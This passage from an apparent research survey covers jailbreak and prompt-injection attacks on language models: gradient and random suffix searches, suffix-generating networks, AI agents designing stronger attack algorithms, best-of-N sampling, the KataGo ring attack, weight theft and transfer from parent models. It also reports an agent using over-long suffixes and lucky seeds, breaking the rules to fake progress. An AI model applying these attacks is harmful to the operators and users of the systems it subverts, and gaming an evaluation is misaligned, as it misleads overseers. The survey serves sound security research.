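| Model | Forced opening | Reward on the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma 1.1 2B | 57% | 88% |
| Gemma 1.1 7B | 63% | 87% |
| Llama 2 7B | 32% | 56% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 73% |
| Vicuna 1.5 7B | 86% | 95% |

They also attacked a version of Llama 3 8B with circuit breakers, a defence that disrupts the model's activations when it starts to produce harmful content. The success rate rose from 2% to 23%. The 50% figure in the paper's abstract covers only requests on which the attack had already succeeded against the undefended model, and the search started from that model's harmful answers.

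The same judge guided the search on these models and scored the final answers, so part of the gain could come from exploiting the judge's mistakes. Geisler and colleagues checked a random sample of replies and saw no systematic problem of this kind.

They also tested how much the gradient contributes. When they replaced GCG's gradient-guided swaps with random ones and used the new loss only to choose the best swap, the attack still did much better than ordinary GCG. Gradient-guided swaps improved it further, but the choice of loss mattered more than how the swaps were chosen.

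### Search without gradients

Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2025), in *Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, use no gradients. They write a prompt by hand that encourages the model to comply, add a suffix of 25 tokens, and change a few neighbouring tokens in the suffix at random. They keep the change if it raises the probability that the reply starts with a chosen word, and undo it otherwise. They repeat this up to 10,000 times. For a difficult request, they start from a suffix that worked on an easier one.

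They tested this on 50 harmful requests and counted a success only if GPT-4 gave the reply the maximum harmfulness score. On Llama 2 7B, the hand-written prompt alone never worked. Adding random search raised the success rate to 50%, close to the 54% other researchers had measured for GCG, and reusing earlier suffixes raised it to 100%. The full method also reached 100% on the versions with 13 and 70 billion weights.

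These results depend on human skill as well as on the search. The team adapted the prompt to some of the models, and against GPT-3.5 Turbo the prompt worked every time without any search.

The search needs only the probabilities of output tokens. OpenAI's public interface revealed some of these, so the team could run the search directly against GPT-4o. Anthropic's interface did not, so the team had to attack the Claude models in other ways. An attacker who has a copy of a model can always get these probabilities from it.

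### Models that write suffixes

All these searches start over, or nearly so, for each new request. An attacker can instead train a model on the results of past searches to write suffixes in one go. AmpleGCG (2024) was trained on successful GCG suffixes and proposes many candidates for any request. *SALSA* (Rajput et al., 2026) uses a much smaller network that does not take the request as input.

The network was trained on 1,686 suffixes that GCG had produced on three small open models. Its first half compresses a suffix into a list of numbers, and its second half rebuilds the suffix from that list. Training also pushes the numbers to follow a bell curve. To generate a new suffix, the attacker draws random numbers from that curve and passes them through the second half.

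Rajput and colleagues tried 100 new suffixes on each request and counted a success if any worked. The success rate was 96% on Llama 2 13B and 100% on Vicuna and Mistral, although none of the training suffixes came from these models. AmpleGCG-Plus, the successor to AmpleGCG, did about as well but took 3.46 seconds per request to generate its suffixes, compared with 0.041 seconds for SALSA. A GCG search took 367 seconds. SALSA's time excludes the original searches and the time to test 100 suffixes on the model.

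A single SALSA suffix worked on only 5% of requests to Llama 2 13B. If 100 suffixes each had an independent 5% chance, at least one would work 99% of the time, so the high success rate mostly reflects the number of tries. More tries also give the judge more chances to be wrong. If a judge mistook 1% of harmless replies for harmful ones, and its errors were independent, it would wrongly report at least one success in 63% of batches of 100 harmless replies. Four people rated a sample of 20 replies that the judge had counted as successes and gave them an average of 4.26 out of 5 for harmfulness, so many of the successes were probably real.

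Someone with a copy can test all 100 suffixes privately and send only one that works.

### AI agents that redesign the attack

The improvements described so far came from people finding and fixing weaknesses in existing attacks. *Claudini* (2026) describes an attempt to automate that work. The researchers gave an AI coding agent, Claude Opus 4.6, the code and results of 33 published attacks and asked it to design a better one. In each round, the agent read the earlier results, wrote a new algorithm, ran it and examined the outcome. The agent wrote only the programs that search for suffixes, not the suffixes themselves. Each new program was added to the collection so that the agent could build on it in later rounds.

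In the main experiment, each program had to find 15 tokens that made a model output a particular sequence of 10 random tokens. Because the sequence was random, it had no meaning that a program could exploit. The agent ran 100 experiments, starting on Qwen 2.5 7B and moving to Llama 2 7B and then Gemma 7B when progress stalled.

Published attacks often run with settings not tuned for the task, which would make them easy to beat. The researchers therefore used Optuna, a standard tuning program, to try 100 combinations of settings for each of 25 published attacks. The agent beat the best tuned attack by its sixth experiment. The researchers also repeated the exercise with three other AI models. The table gives the average loss (lower is better) on Qwen 2.5 7B for the sequences used in development and for new ones.

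| Source of the algorithm | Development sequences | New sequences |
|---|---|---|
| Strongest published attack, default settings | 3.78 | 4.02 |
| The same attack after tuning | 1.70 | 2.45 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.12 | 0.26 |
| Kimi K2.6 | 0.28 | 0.24 |
| GPT-5.5 | 1.06 | 2.10 |
| GLM 5.1 | 1.89 | 3.64 |

The researchers ran Claude's best algorithm, its 82nd version, on Meta-SecAlign-70B, a Llama model trained to resist prompt injection. In each of 50 tests, the user asked for something harmless, and untrusted text told the model to output a particular word instead. The algorithm added a 20-token suffix to the untrusted text. It succeeded in all 50 tests, while the best published attack, after tuning, succeeded in 82%. Claude had developed the algorithm without working on prompt injection or any version of Meta-SecAlign. On the smaller 8-billion-weight version, Claude's algorithm succeeded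 in 84% of tests and Kimi's in 92%.

The algorithm worked on the new model, but the researchers still had to search for new suffixes using Meta-SecAlign's own weights. The result therefore applies to an attacker who has a copy of the target model. Forcing one word is also easier than forcing a full command, though the agent had developed the algorithm on sequences of ten tokens.

In a separate experiment, the agents' algorithms also beat every published attack on a safeguard model, which screens messages for harmful content.

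Most of the progress came from recombining and tuning known parts, and the researchers saw no fundamentally new algorithm. Version 82 derives from a published method that, like Soft-GCG, searches over mixtures of tokens. Claude combined this method with a published way of rescaling gradients inside the model, added an idea from one of its own variants, and then tried dozens of settings. Its more original contributions were ways to get the search unstuck, such as replacing some tokens at random after a long stretch without improvement. Kimi independently arrived at the same basic idea.

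The agents did much worse without the library of earlier attacks. When the researchers supplied only GCG and internet access, Claude's best loss on the development sequences was 2.12, compared with 0.12 with the library, and GPT-5.5's was 6.03, compared with 1.06. Claude's result was still better than that of the strongest published attack with default settings, but worse than that of the same attack after tuning. Claude also used another published method that it found online.

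Some of the apparent progress was false. In one run, after Claude stopped finding real improvements, it began using suffixes longer than the rules allowed and searching for lucky random seeds. This lowered the loss in development but didn't help on new examples. GPT-5.5 designed an attack that put all ten target tokens in the 15-token input at the start. This attack had a lower loss on new sequences than any algorithm in the table but did worse on Meta-SecAlign than the tuned published attacks. The researchers excluded it from the main comparison. Automated attack design needs separate tests to tell which improvements are real.

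The researchers regard their results as a lower bound on what such agents can do. Their set-up made the agent run a complete attack to test each idea, while a person would try out smaller pieces first. *AutoRISE* (2026), in which an agent also rewrites attack programs, suggests that giving the agent more freedom leads to better attacks. Its attacks improved when the agent could choose from a library of strategies as well as adjust settings, and again when it could rewrite the whole program.

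## How much computation the search takes and how reliable the result is

An attacker searching for a suffix uses most of the computation to run the copy on trial prompts, so the total depends mainly on the size of the model and the number of runs. The usual unit is the FLOP, one arithmetic operation on decimal numbers. A model does about one multiplication and one addition per weight for each token it processes, so running it once on a text (a forward pass) takes about 2 × N × L FLOP, where N is the number of weights and L is the number of tokens.

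### The cost of a search

Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues (2026) use this rule in *Risk Under Pressure* to calculate how much computation GCG takes. In their version, each step computes one gradient and tries 128 candidate suffixes. They count the gradient as three forward passes, which includes an allowance for GCG's extra bookkeeping, so one step takes as much computation as 131 forward passes. They also count the computation needed to generate a reply and have another model judge it. The table leaves this out because an attacker can do it less often. The table's figures assume 100 tokens of prompt and suffix.

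| Size of the copy | One step | 500 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 7 billion weights | 1.8 × 10¹⁴ FLOP | 9.2 × 10¹⁶ FLOP |
| 70 billion weights | 1.8 × 10¹⁵ FLOP | 9.2 × 10¹⁷ FLOP |
| 1 trillion weights (hypothetical) | 2.6 × 10¹⁶ FLOP | 1.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP |

The original GCG tries 512 candidates per step, so it takes about four times as much computation. The computation also grows with the length of the text. Hiding an instruction in a 10,000-token document takes up to 100 times as much, though the attacker can avoid some of this by storing the model's computations for the text before the suffix. Some large models use only a fraction of their weights for each token, which reduces the computation in proportion.

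The compute limits in *Claudini*, where AI agents designed the attacks, are close to these estimates. Each attack could use 10¹⁷ FLOP on the 8-billion-weight version of Meta-SecAlign and 10¹⁸ FLOP on the 70-billion version, enough in either case for roughly 500 steps of the kind in the table. Each attack on a 20-billion-weight safeguard model could use 3 × 10¹⁷ FLOP. Within that limit, the agents' best algorithm got 80% of harmful queries past the safeguard, compared with 48% for the best published attack.

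Training a model takes far more computation than attacking it. The forward and backward passes for each training token take about 6 FLOP per weight. A 500-step search therefore takes as much computation as training the same model on about 2.2 million tokens, whatever the model's size, and developers train large models on trillions of tokens. If the developer of the trillion-weight model used 10 trillion, training took 6 × 10²⁵ FLOP, about 4.6 million times as much as the search. A thief could run a million searches with less than a quarter of the computation used for training.

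Counting FLOP leaves out practical difficulties such as memory speed and how well the work divides among processors, as Ehghaghi and colleagues acknowledge. At two bytes per weight, a trillion-weight copy takes up 2 terabytes, so the attacker needs at least 25 processors with 80 gigabytes of memory each to load it. If each ran at 2 × 10¹⁴ FLOP per second, the 500 steps would take about 45 minutes. Real searches can be much less efficient. The team's GCG runs took 3 to 10 hours on a single processor for 200 requests, with at most ten steps per request and no model larger than 8 billion weights. For most attackers with a very large copy, getting the hardware is probably a bigger obstacle than paying for the processor time.

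### Success as a function of computation

Studies usually report how often an attack succeeds within a fixed number of attempts, even though one attempt may take hundreds of times as much computation as another. Ehghaghi and colleagues instead plot risk-compute curves, which show the share of requests on which the attack succeeds against the average computation spent per request. Suppose each step takes 200 TFLOP (a TFLOP is 10¹² FLOP) and the attacker has four requests. One succeeds at the first step, one at the second, and two never do. The curve reaches 25% at 200 TFLOP and 50% at 350. It then stays flat while the average rises to 1,150 TFLOP by the tenth step.

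The team tested ten open models from three families on two sets of harmful requests, with a version of Llama 3.1 as the judge. Besides GCG, they ran two attacks that use no gradients. In PAIR, a second language model rewrites the request after each refusal. JailBroken picks at random from eight stock ways of presenting the request, such as a role-play or a different text encoding. These are the results for the Qwen2.5 models on the larger set of 200 requests:

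| Size of the model | GCG, cost to reach 50% success | PAIR | Templates | GCG, success within ten steps | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 billion weights | 20 TFLOP | 16 TFLOP | 8 TFLOP | 99% | 99% |
| 3 billion | 174 TFLOP | 34 TFLOP | 13 TFLOP | 81% | 98% |
| 7 billion | 400 TFLOP | 39 TFLOP | 23 TFLOP | 73% | 94% |

Template attacks took the least compute on every model, so gradient-based attacks aren't always the most efficient choice, even for someone who has the weights. The gap widens with model size because GCG runs the target model more than a hundred times per step, while a template attack runs it once. GCG takes 20 times as much compute on the largest model as on the smallest, but the largest also has 14 times as many weights, so most of the increase comes from the extra compute each step needs. The fall in GCG's success rate from 99% to 73% is better evidence that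 larger models are more resistant to it.

More safety training didn't always make a model harder to attack with GCG. Qwen3 4B has a variant with extra reinforcement learning for safety. PAIR's success rate within ten steps fell from 98% on the ordinary model to 75% on the variant, but GCG's rose from 36% to 67%. The team attributes this to the extra training using prompts in natural language, which look nothing like GCG's suffixes.

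These figures all describe only the start of a search, because the team stopped every attack after ten steps, while a normal GCG run has 500. By the compute formula, 400 TFLOP is enough for only about two steps on the 7-billion-weight model, and two steps can change at most two of the suffix's 20 tokens. Many of those requests probably needed hardly any optimisation, and the experiment can't show what a full search would add.

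The judge may also have counted too many answers as successes. In one of the paper's examples, PAIR rewrote a request about pirating files without getting caught into one about sharing open-source software efficiently, and the judge counted the harmless answer as a success. Eddoubi and colleagues reported a 45% success rate for GCG on a similar Qwen2.5 model, compared with 73% here, though they used GPT-4 as the judge and different requests.

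The absolute amounts of computation are also uncertain. Under the formula, one call to the judge at the paper's average text length takes about 32 TFLOP, four times the total reported for templates on the smallest model. The judge's computation must therefore be counted some other way in the published totals. The large gap between GCG and templates on the bigger models is more reliable than any single figure.

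The experiment covered only harmful requests, which an attacker with an exact copy has less reason to pursue. None of the templates was designed to sit inside a web page and make an assistant issue one exact command. The compute figures in *Claudini* are more relevant to that task.

### How many tests the attacker needs

If an attacker tests an input on the copy in n independently chosen contexts and it works every time, the attacker can be 95% confident that the input's true failure rate is below about 3/n. If the failure rate were p, the chance of seeing no failures would be (1 − p)ⁿ, which falls to 5% when p is about 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3.

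By this rule, the 50 successes out of 50 on Meta-SecAlign-70B show only that the attack fails less than about 6% of the time. Showing that it fails less than 0.1% of the time would take 3,000 successes in a row. On a copy with 7 billion weights, 3,000 tests with 100 tokens of prompt and 250 of reply each take about 1.5 × 10¹⁶ FLOP, a sixth of the computation the 500-step search takes. The tests take even less if the attacker needs only the first few words of each reply.

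The same reasoning applies to a defender who has never seen an attack succeed. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026), a study of jailbreaks by repeated sampling, estimates its uncertainty by resampling the observed results. When there are no successes, this method gives a range of 0% to 0%. The paper gives the exact upper limit as 3.6%, the figure for 100 trials with a two-sided interval. The 3/n rule gives 3% because it puts the whole 5% chance of error on one side.

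The rule fails if the attacker uses the same tests to choose the input. If they have 1,000 candidates that each work 90% of the time, each candidate has about a 0.5% chance of passing 50 tests in a row, so around five will pass by luck. An attacker who picks one of these and claims a failure rate below 6% is wrong, because the true rate is 10%. They need to test the chosen input again in new contexts, which is easy with a copy of the model.

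A harder problem is that the tests have to resemble the situations in which the target will read the input. Three thousand successes with one guess at the operator's instructions give little information about how the input works with different instructions. If an input always works in the kinds of context the attacker thought of, and these make up 80% of real cases, it may still fail in the other 20%, however many tests it has passed. Repetition within a context doesn't help either. An attacker who runs 100 tests in each of ten contexts has 1,000 results but only ten independent samples of context, and ten successes leave a possible failure rate of about 26%. (The 3/n rule is too rough for so few trials and would give 30%.)

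The attacker can make the statistical error very small, but not the error from guessing the context wrong. They can reduce the second error by learning more about the target's instructions, filters and usual documents, or by using a product they can buy and study themselves.

### Repeated sampling without a copy

Someone without the weights can also try many inputs, but only on the target model itself. *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (Hughes, Price and colleagues, 2024) tested the simplest method, best-of-N sampling, on commercial models. A program makes random changes to a harmful request, such as scrambling letters or changing capitals, and sends each version to the model until one gets a harmful answer or it has made N attempts. The method needs no gradients or output probabilities.

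The team tried this on 159 requests and checked apparent successes by hand. With 10,000 attempts per request, it worked on 89% of requests to GPT-4o and 78% to Claude 3.5 Sonnet. With 100 attempts, it worked on 50% and 41%, and the whole GPT-4o experiment at that level cost $9. Asking Claude once in plain wording worked 0.6% of the time. With 500 attempts, the success rate on Claude was about 3.5 times as high with random changes as when the team sent the same request unchanged each time.

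The prompts that best-of-N finds are unreliable. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful prompts again, they got harmful answers only about 20% of the time. This hardly matters to someone who wants information and needs only one answer, but it matters a lot to an attacker who can plant only one document in someone else's system. With a copy of the model, that attacker could keep searching for a more reliable prompt.

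The operator can also see every attempt in a best-of-N attack, unlike in a search on a copy. Ten thousand garbled versions of the same forbidden request are easy to notice, and the operator can block the account long before the attacker has sent them all.

Researchers disagree about how much more attempts would raise best-of-N's success rate. Hughes and colleagues found that the success rate followed a power law, in which its negative logarithm shrinks in proportion to a power of N, the number of attempts. Using results from the first 1,000 attempts on text, they predicted the success rate after 10,000 with an average error of 4.4 percentage points. They suggested that the method might eventually succeed on any request.

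A smooth curve like this can come from averaging over requests of very different difficulty. Suppose half the requests succeed on 50% of attempts and the other half on 0.01%. The overall success rate is about 50% after ten attempts, 55% after 1,000 and 82% after 10,000. The slow rise comes entirely from the difficult half. *Escaping Alignment* (2026) finds that success does not follow a clean power law, and attributes an apparent speed-up at large N to the limited number of requests in the datasets. In *Depth, Not Breadth*, some requests succeeded on nearly every attempt, while many never succeeded in 100 attempts. Its analysis had to allow for a group of requests with no chance of success, which counts against the idea that any request will succeed given enough attempts.

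Some of the successes may be the judge's mistakes, as with SALSA's batches of 100 suffixes. When Nguyen and colleagues sent a model the same unchanged requests many times, the success rate was 100% if they counted any reply without a refusal phrase. The rate fell to 50% with a stricter judge, and to 42% when they read the replies informally themselves. They don't determine how much of the remaining success is real compliance and how much is incoherent text that the judge wrongly accepts.

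### An attack on a superhuman Go program

The best-documented case of attacking a system through a frozen copy comes from the board game Go. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022), Wang, Gleave and colleagues attacked KataGo, then the strongest Go program available to the public. KataGo combines a neural network, which suggests moves and estimates who is winning, with a search that looks ahead from the current position. It plays better the more positions it examines, and with 4,096 per move it is already much stronger than the best human players.

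The researchers ran KataGo's network on any position they liked, which anyone with a copy can do, but didn't use its weights or gradients. They trained a second program, the adversary, in games against the copy. The adversary learned only from its own moves, so that it would learn to exploit KataGo rather than imitate it. To plan ahead, it ran KataGo's network to predict the replies. An untrained adversary would lose every game to KataGo at full strength, so it started against early versions that KataGo's developers had published and moved on to a stronger one whenever it was winning often enough. KataGo stayed fixed during each stage, so a weakness the adversary found in one game was still there in the next.

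The first adversary got KataGo to pass too early, which ended the game while the adversary was ahead under the scoring rules for computer Go. It won 99.9% of games when KataGo played without looking ahead, and training it took 0.13% of the computation used to train KataGo. After the team added a rule that stopped KataGo from passing too early, the adversary lost all of its next 1,000 games.

Repeating the training against the protected program produced a much stronger attack. The new adversary gets KataGo to build a large ring of connected stones, then surrounds and captures it. KataGo typically estimates its chance of winning at above 99% until shortly before the capture, often until one move before. The adversary otherwise plays poorly and loses to human amateurs.

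Training this adversary took about 14% as much computation as training KataGo, a far larger share than a suffix search needs. It had to learn to steer a whole game against an opponent that answers every move, without gradients from KataGo. It won all 1,048 games against the protected KataGo when KataGo played without look-ahead, so by the 3/n rule its failure rate in that setting was below 0.3%. Against the unprotected program, it won 97.3% of games when KataGo examined 4,096 positions per move, 82% at a million and 72% at ten million, where a single move can take more than an hour. Against two other superhuman programs, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo, it won 6.1% and 3.5% of games.

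People can carry out the attack without a computer's help. One of the researchers, a Go expert, studied the adversary's games and then won more than 90% of his own games against a top-ranked KataGo program that someone outside the team ran on a public server. He also won after giving it nine extra stones at the start, an advantage with which a human professional would beat almost anyone. Other players have since used the method against Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo, FineArt and Sai. The search on the copy therefore found a general strategy that people can understand and adapt, which is more useful than a fixed sequence of moves.

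### Attempts to repair KataGo

KataGo's developers began training it on ring positions in December 2022, using them as the starting point for 0.08% of its practice games. By May 2023, the original adversary had lost all 50 test games against a new version of KataGo that examined just 32 positions per move. Wang and colleagues then trained the adversary further against the repaired versions, and it won 47% of games against the same network when that network examined 4,096 positions per move. The retrained adversary still used a ring but built it slightly differently.

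Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three repairs more thoroughly. The first was the developers' own, which by then had run for much longer. For the second, they alternated between training an adversary and training KataGo to beat it, for nine rounds. For the third, they built a new Go program with a vision transformer instead of KataGo's usual type of neural network, which works mainly with local patterns, in case that design caused the weakness. They trained new adversaries against all three.

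| Repaired program | New attack | Positions examined per move | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, December 2023 | Not a ring | 512 | 91% |
| KataGo, December 2023 | Ring | 4,096 | 65% |
| KataGo, May 2024 | Larger ring | 65,536 | 56% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, separately trained adversary | 512 | 81% |
| KataGo after nine rounds | Ring, last adversary in the series | 65,536 | 42% |
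| Vision transformer | Ring | 65,536 | 78% |

The attack without a ring was new. KataGo needlessly gave away two stones, and the rules against repeating a position then stopped it from recapturing. The adversary for this attack needed 6% as much computation as KataGo's training.

The repairs made attacks harder. *Beyond the Board*, a summary by the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that the ring attack on the December 2023 version won 65% of games at 4,096 positions per move but 27% at 65,536. After the nine rounds, the separately trained adversary won 81% of games at 512 positions but only 4% at 4,096. Training it took less than 5% of the computation used to train the program it attacked. The last adversary in the series still worked at 65,536 positions, but training it took 26% as much computation as training its target.

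KataGo quickly learned to beat each adversary, usually winning more than 95% of games, but did not learn to defend against this kind of attack in general, as a person would. The new rings differed in size, position and the stones inside them, and human players found them all about equally easy to defend against. The result for the vision transformer suggests that KataGo's usual network design isn't the cause. Tseng and colleagues suspect the training method, because a program that only plays against itself may never meet an opponent that builds such positions. They think training on a large enough variety of attacks might still work, but in their nine rounds, finding the attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to resist them.

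*Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (Ju, Wu and colleagues, 2024) reports a more encouraging result for a network that mixes the two designs. On 24 games supplied by Wang and colleagues, the mixed network reduced the estimated probability of a successful attack from 70% to 24%. But these games were records of an existing attack, and earlier repairs had also worked against existing attacks. Training a new adversary against the mixed network would be a fairer test.

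The Chinese news site 凤凰网 reported in *围棋八冠王柯洁分享必赢AI方式* (2026) that Ke Jie, a Chinese professional with eight world titles who had lost to AlphaGo, said in a livestream that someone who deliberately played like a fool could now beat the best programs. He credited people who had pitted very weak programs against strong ones and then found that humans could win the same way, even after giving the program nine stones. He believed he would have beaten AlphaGo if he had known the trick when they played. This is one player's account, without measured win rates, but the researchers' own expert had also beaten KataGo after giving it nine stones.

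## Kinds of copy and how well attacks carry over to the original

An input that works on the attacker's copy may fail on the target. An input "transfers" if it succeeds on a model other than the one used to find it, which depends mainly on how closely the two models match. The attacker may have an exact copy, with the same weights as the target; an ancestor, the open model that a company trained further to make its private one; an imitation, trained on the target's outputs; or an unrelated model, with no direct connection to the target.

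### Exact copies

Attackers can get many exact copies legally. Companies often build products on open-weight models, so an attacker who knows which model a product uses can download the same file. CBS News' *Open-weight AI models are more vulnerable to manipulation and can lack oversight* reports that China has embraced open-weight releases, and that researchers see it narrowing the capability gap with the United States. Phones, browsers and security software also contain models that run on the user's device. The developer can encrypt the file, but the device has to decrypt the weights to use them, so it is hard to keep them from the device's owner. The buyer also gets much of the software around the model.

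The weights of a closed model get out only through a leak or a theft. *Securing AI Model Weights* (RAND, 2024) counts one definite leak of a leading model, Meta's LLaMA in 2023, and one arguable leak, a Mistral model in 2024. Meta had already given LLaMA to outside researchers when a copy appeared online, and an employee of a Mistral customer leaked the other model, so neither leak required a break-in.

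As of early December 2026, there seems to be no publicly known case of outsiders stealing the weights of a leading closed model. This is weak evidence that it hasn't happened, because many of the national security experts RAND interviewed said that most of the highly resourced state attacks they knew of had never become public.

RAND interviewed 32 experts, 14 of them senior staff at leading AI companies, and listed 38 ways in which an attacker could get closer to a model's weights. These range from stolen passwords to bribery and armed break-ins. Eight of them were probably feasible only for states. RAND then defined five security levels, each of which should stop one class of attacker and all the weaker ones:

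| Security level | Strongest attacker it should stop |
|---|---|
| 1 | Amateurs |
| 2 | Professional hackers looking for easy opportunities |
| 3 | Criminal syndicates and insiders |
| 4 | Standard operations by leading state hacking organisations |
| 5 | Top-priority operations by the most capable states |

The Financial Times reported on 4 December 2026 that security reviews had placed OpenAI and Anthropic at or just below RAND's security level three (SL-3), according to two people familiar with the matter (Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI and Anthropic 'Highly Vulnerable' to Nation-State Hackers, Security Reviews Warn*). A company at this level can keep out criminals without state support, but can't reliably stop skilled hackers who work for a government. Brianna Rosen, a former White House official who has studied both companies' security, said on the record that they were "not even fully at Rand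 SL-3".

Anthropic disputed how the report described the reviews, and said that RAND did them without access to its internal systems. Reuters could not independently verify the story. The exact level is therefore uncertain, but Anthropic's August risk report supports the main point. According to Faisal, it describes sophisticated insiders, and governments that use previously unknown software flaws, as "out of scope" for the company's current safeguards. It adds that no other leading developer can stop them either. *AI labs hire from US intelligence to fight state espionage* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the companies are now recruiting from US intelligence agencies.

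States are therefore the most likely to steal a leading model's weights, at least for now. They are also best able to use them, because running such a large model takes a lot of hardware. The files' size helps defenders a little, because copying terabytes out of a company's network is easier to notice than copying a document.

### Same weights, different surroundings

Two models with the same weights compute the same probabilities from the same sequence of tokens, apart from small rounding differences between machines. An attack that works on an exact copy would therefore transfer almost perfectly if the target received the same input. In practice, the target's input also includes a system prompt, which contains the operator's instructions, and often a user's request, earlier messages and other documents.

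This extra text matters because a language model computes each token's activations partly from the tokens before it. The same suffix therefore produces different activations, and a different loss, after a different system prompt. A suffix optimised for one system prompt may depend on some detail of that prompt, such as its last few words.

The remedy is to search with many system prompts and documents at once. If the attacker writes K plausible contexts, c₁ to c_K, they can look for the input s that minimises the average loss:

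L(s) = (1/K) × [ℓ(s, c₁) + … + ℓ(s, c_K)]

Here ℓ is the usual loss for forcing the desired output in one context. Suppose the attacker wants an assistant to issue a particular command and has two candidate inputs. These invented numbers give the probability of the command with four different system prompts:

| Input | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Prompt 4 | Average loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
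| A | 99% | 2% | 5% | 1% | 2.88 |
| B | 80% | 75% | 85% | 70% | 0.26 |

An attacker who searched only with the first prompt would choose A, which works slightly better than B with that prompt but much worse overall. If the target uses the third prompt, A works 5% of the time and B works 85%.

Searching with K contexts takes about K times as much computation. With 25 contexts, the 500-step search on a 70-billion-weight copy would take about 2.3 × 10¹⁹ FLOP, which is tiny compared with training the model. There is good evidence that this kind of averaging generalises. The universal suffixes of Zou and colleagues worked almost as well on new requests as on those used in the search. However, the requests were all of a similar kind, and a real system prompt may have features that none of the attacker's guesses cover.

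Sampling is another difference. If the software always picks the most likely token, the attacker only has to make each token of the command more likely than its rivals. Most services instead pick tokens at random according to their probabilities, or a sharpened version of them. If a command has ten tokens and the model gives each a probability of 95%, it produces the whole command only about 60% of the time. To reach 99%, the attacker has to raise each token's probability to about 99.9%, which means continuing the search well after the copy first produces the command.

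Many current models also write their reasoning before they answer. This sampled reasoning becomes part of the context for the answer, so the attacker can't know exactly which tokens will precede the command. They can run the copy many times to see what reasoning it tends to produce, and include varied examples in the search.

Filters are harder to account for because an operator may check inputs and outputs with separate models that the attacker doesn't have. If an input controls the main model 90% of the time but an independent filter lets only 30% of attempts through, the attack succeeds 27% of the time. Testing on the copy would reveal only the 90% rate.

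### Ancestors

An exact copy becomes an ancestor of the target once the operator trains the target further. Many private models also have an ancestor that anyone can download, because adapting an open model costs a company far less than training one from scratch.

Tan, Wen and colleagues (2025), in *One Leak Away*, studied an attacker who has the parent model but never interacts with the private model. They took eight open chat models already trained to refuse harmful requests and fine-tuned each one separately on five public datasets of general instructions, programming and mathematics. Fine-tuning means continuing a model's training on a smaller set of examples. The resulting 40 models still refused nearly all harmful requests, so fine-tuning had not removed their safety training.

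The team ran GCG on 100 harmful requests and had a judge model score the replies. They counted an attack as transferring only if the same prompt worked on both the model used in the search and the fine-tuned target. The table gives success rates averaged over the five targets from each parent. In the last column, the search used Llama 2 7B and Vicuna together, regardless of the target's parent.

| Parent of the target | Search on the target itself | Search on the parent | Search on Llama 2 7B and Vicuna |
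|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 47% | 24% | 40% |
| Llama 2 13B | 30% | 9% | 1% |
| Llama 3 8B | 35% | 12% | 1% |
| DeepSeek 7B | 44% | 17% | 19% |
| Qwen 7B | 48% | 18% | 9% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 59% | 30% | 3% |
| Gemma 7B | 65% | 24% | 10% |
| Baichuan2 7B | 70% | 40% | 22% |

On average, GCG succeeded 50% of the time with the target's own weights and 22% with the parent's, so even fairly light fine-tuning more than halved the attacker's success rate. The parent was still a much better starting point than an unrelated model. The two-model search succeeded 9% of the time on average, excluding the first row, where Llama 2 7B is itself the parent. It did better than the parent only for DeepSeek, and only slightly.

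The comparison isn't perfectly matched, because finding a suffix that works on two models is harder than finding one for a single model. Tan and colleagues also ran GCG on each parent separately and tested the resulting prompts on every family of fine-tuned models. Prompts from the true parent again transferred significantly better than those from other models.

The attacks GCG found using Llama 2 7B and Vicuna hardly ever worked on models descended from Llama 2 13B, even though Meta developed both Llama 2 models and released them together. GCG's attacks seem to carry over better between models that started from the same weights, since two models trained separately can behave alike and still have quite different weights.

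The team then tested whether an attacker could predict which prompts would transfer. They ran each prompt through the parent and recorded the hidden states, the activations passed from one layer to the next. They labelled each prompt by whether it worked on both the parent and a fine-tuned model, then trained a linear probe, a simple classifier that computes a weighted sum of the activations, to predict the label. For Llama 2 7B, a probe trained with some fine-tuned models predicted success on an unseen one with an accuracy of about 75% or more, using activations from roughly the 15th layer onwards. This worked even when the unseen model was fine-tuned on mathematics and the others were not.

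The result suggests that the parent's activations contain information about which attacks will survive fine-tuning, but it may overstate how much. A prompt that fails on the parent gets the same label as one that works on the parent but doesn't transfer. If many prompts in the data failed on the parent, the probe could score well partly by recognising those failures.

The probe is useful to an attacker either way, because its weights give a direction in which to push the activations. Tan and colleagues used this idea to build an attack called Probe-Guided Projection (PGP). The attacker fine-tunes the parent on their own datasets to make several stand-ins for the private model, then trains a probe for each. Next, they randomly change words in a collection of suffixes and keep the versions that move the parent's activations furthest in the directions associated with success and transfer. The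 attack doesn't use the private model until the final test.

PGP succeeded on 63% to 89% of requests, depending on the parent, and averaged 76%. It did better than running GCG on the target itself for all eight families. AutoDAN, an older attack that evolves readable prompts, did better than PGP on four of the families when it had the target's own weights. So PGP's advantage over GCG mainly reflects how weak GCG is, and searching on a parent isn't better than searching on the target.

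The improvement came partly from the search method and partly from the probes. On Llama 2 7B, attacks made with ordinary GCG on the parent transferred 24% of the time. Using PGP's loss with a gradient-guided search raised this to 57%, and then switching the search to random changes raised it to 70%.

PGP also transferred surprisingly well between unrelated models, with success rates above 60% for many pairs. Prompts found on the true parent usually worked best, but those found on Qwen 7B worked better on DeepSeek's descendants than on Qwen's own. Prompts found on Llama 2 13B transferred poorly, with an average success rate of about 37% on other families. A strong attack like PGP therefore depends less on a shared parent than GCG does.

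One explanation is that PGP can start from handwritten jailbreak phrases, which may exploit something most chat models share. These phrases can't explain all of PGP's success, since a well-known collection of handwritten jailbreaks never succeeded more than 9% of the time on the same targets. But not all of that success should count as evidence of weaknesses inherited from a parent.

Several other changes that a company might make hardly affected the attack. The next table shows PGP's average results across the eight parents, for targets fine-tuned on one general dataset.

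| Version of the target | PGP success rate |
|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 75% |
| Fine-tuning that leaves the original weights fixed and adds a small number of new ones | 77% |
| Further training on human preferences | 67% |
| Weights rounded to 8 bits | 76% |
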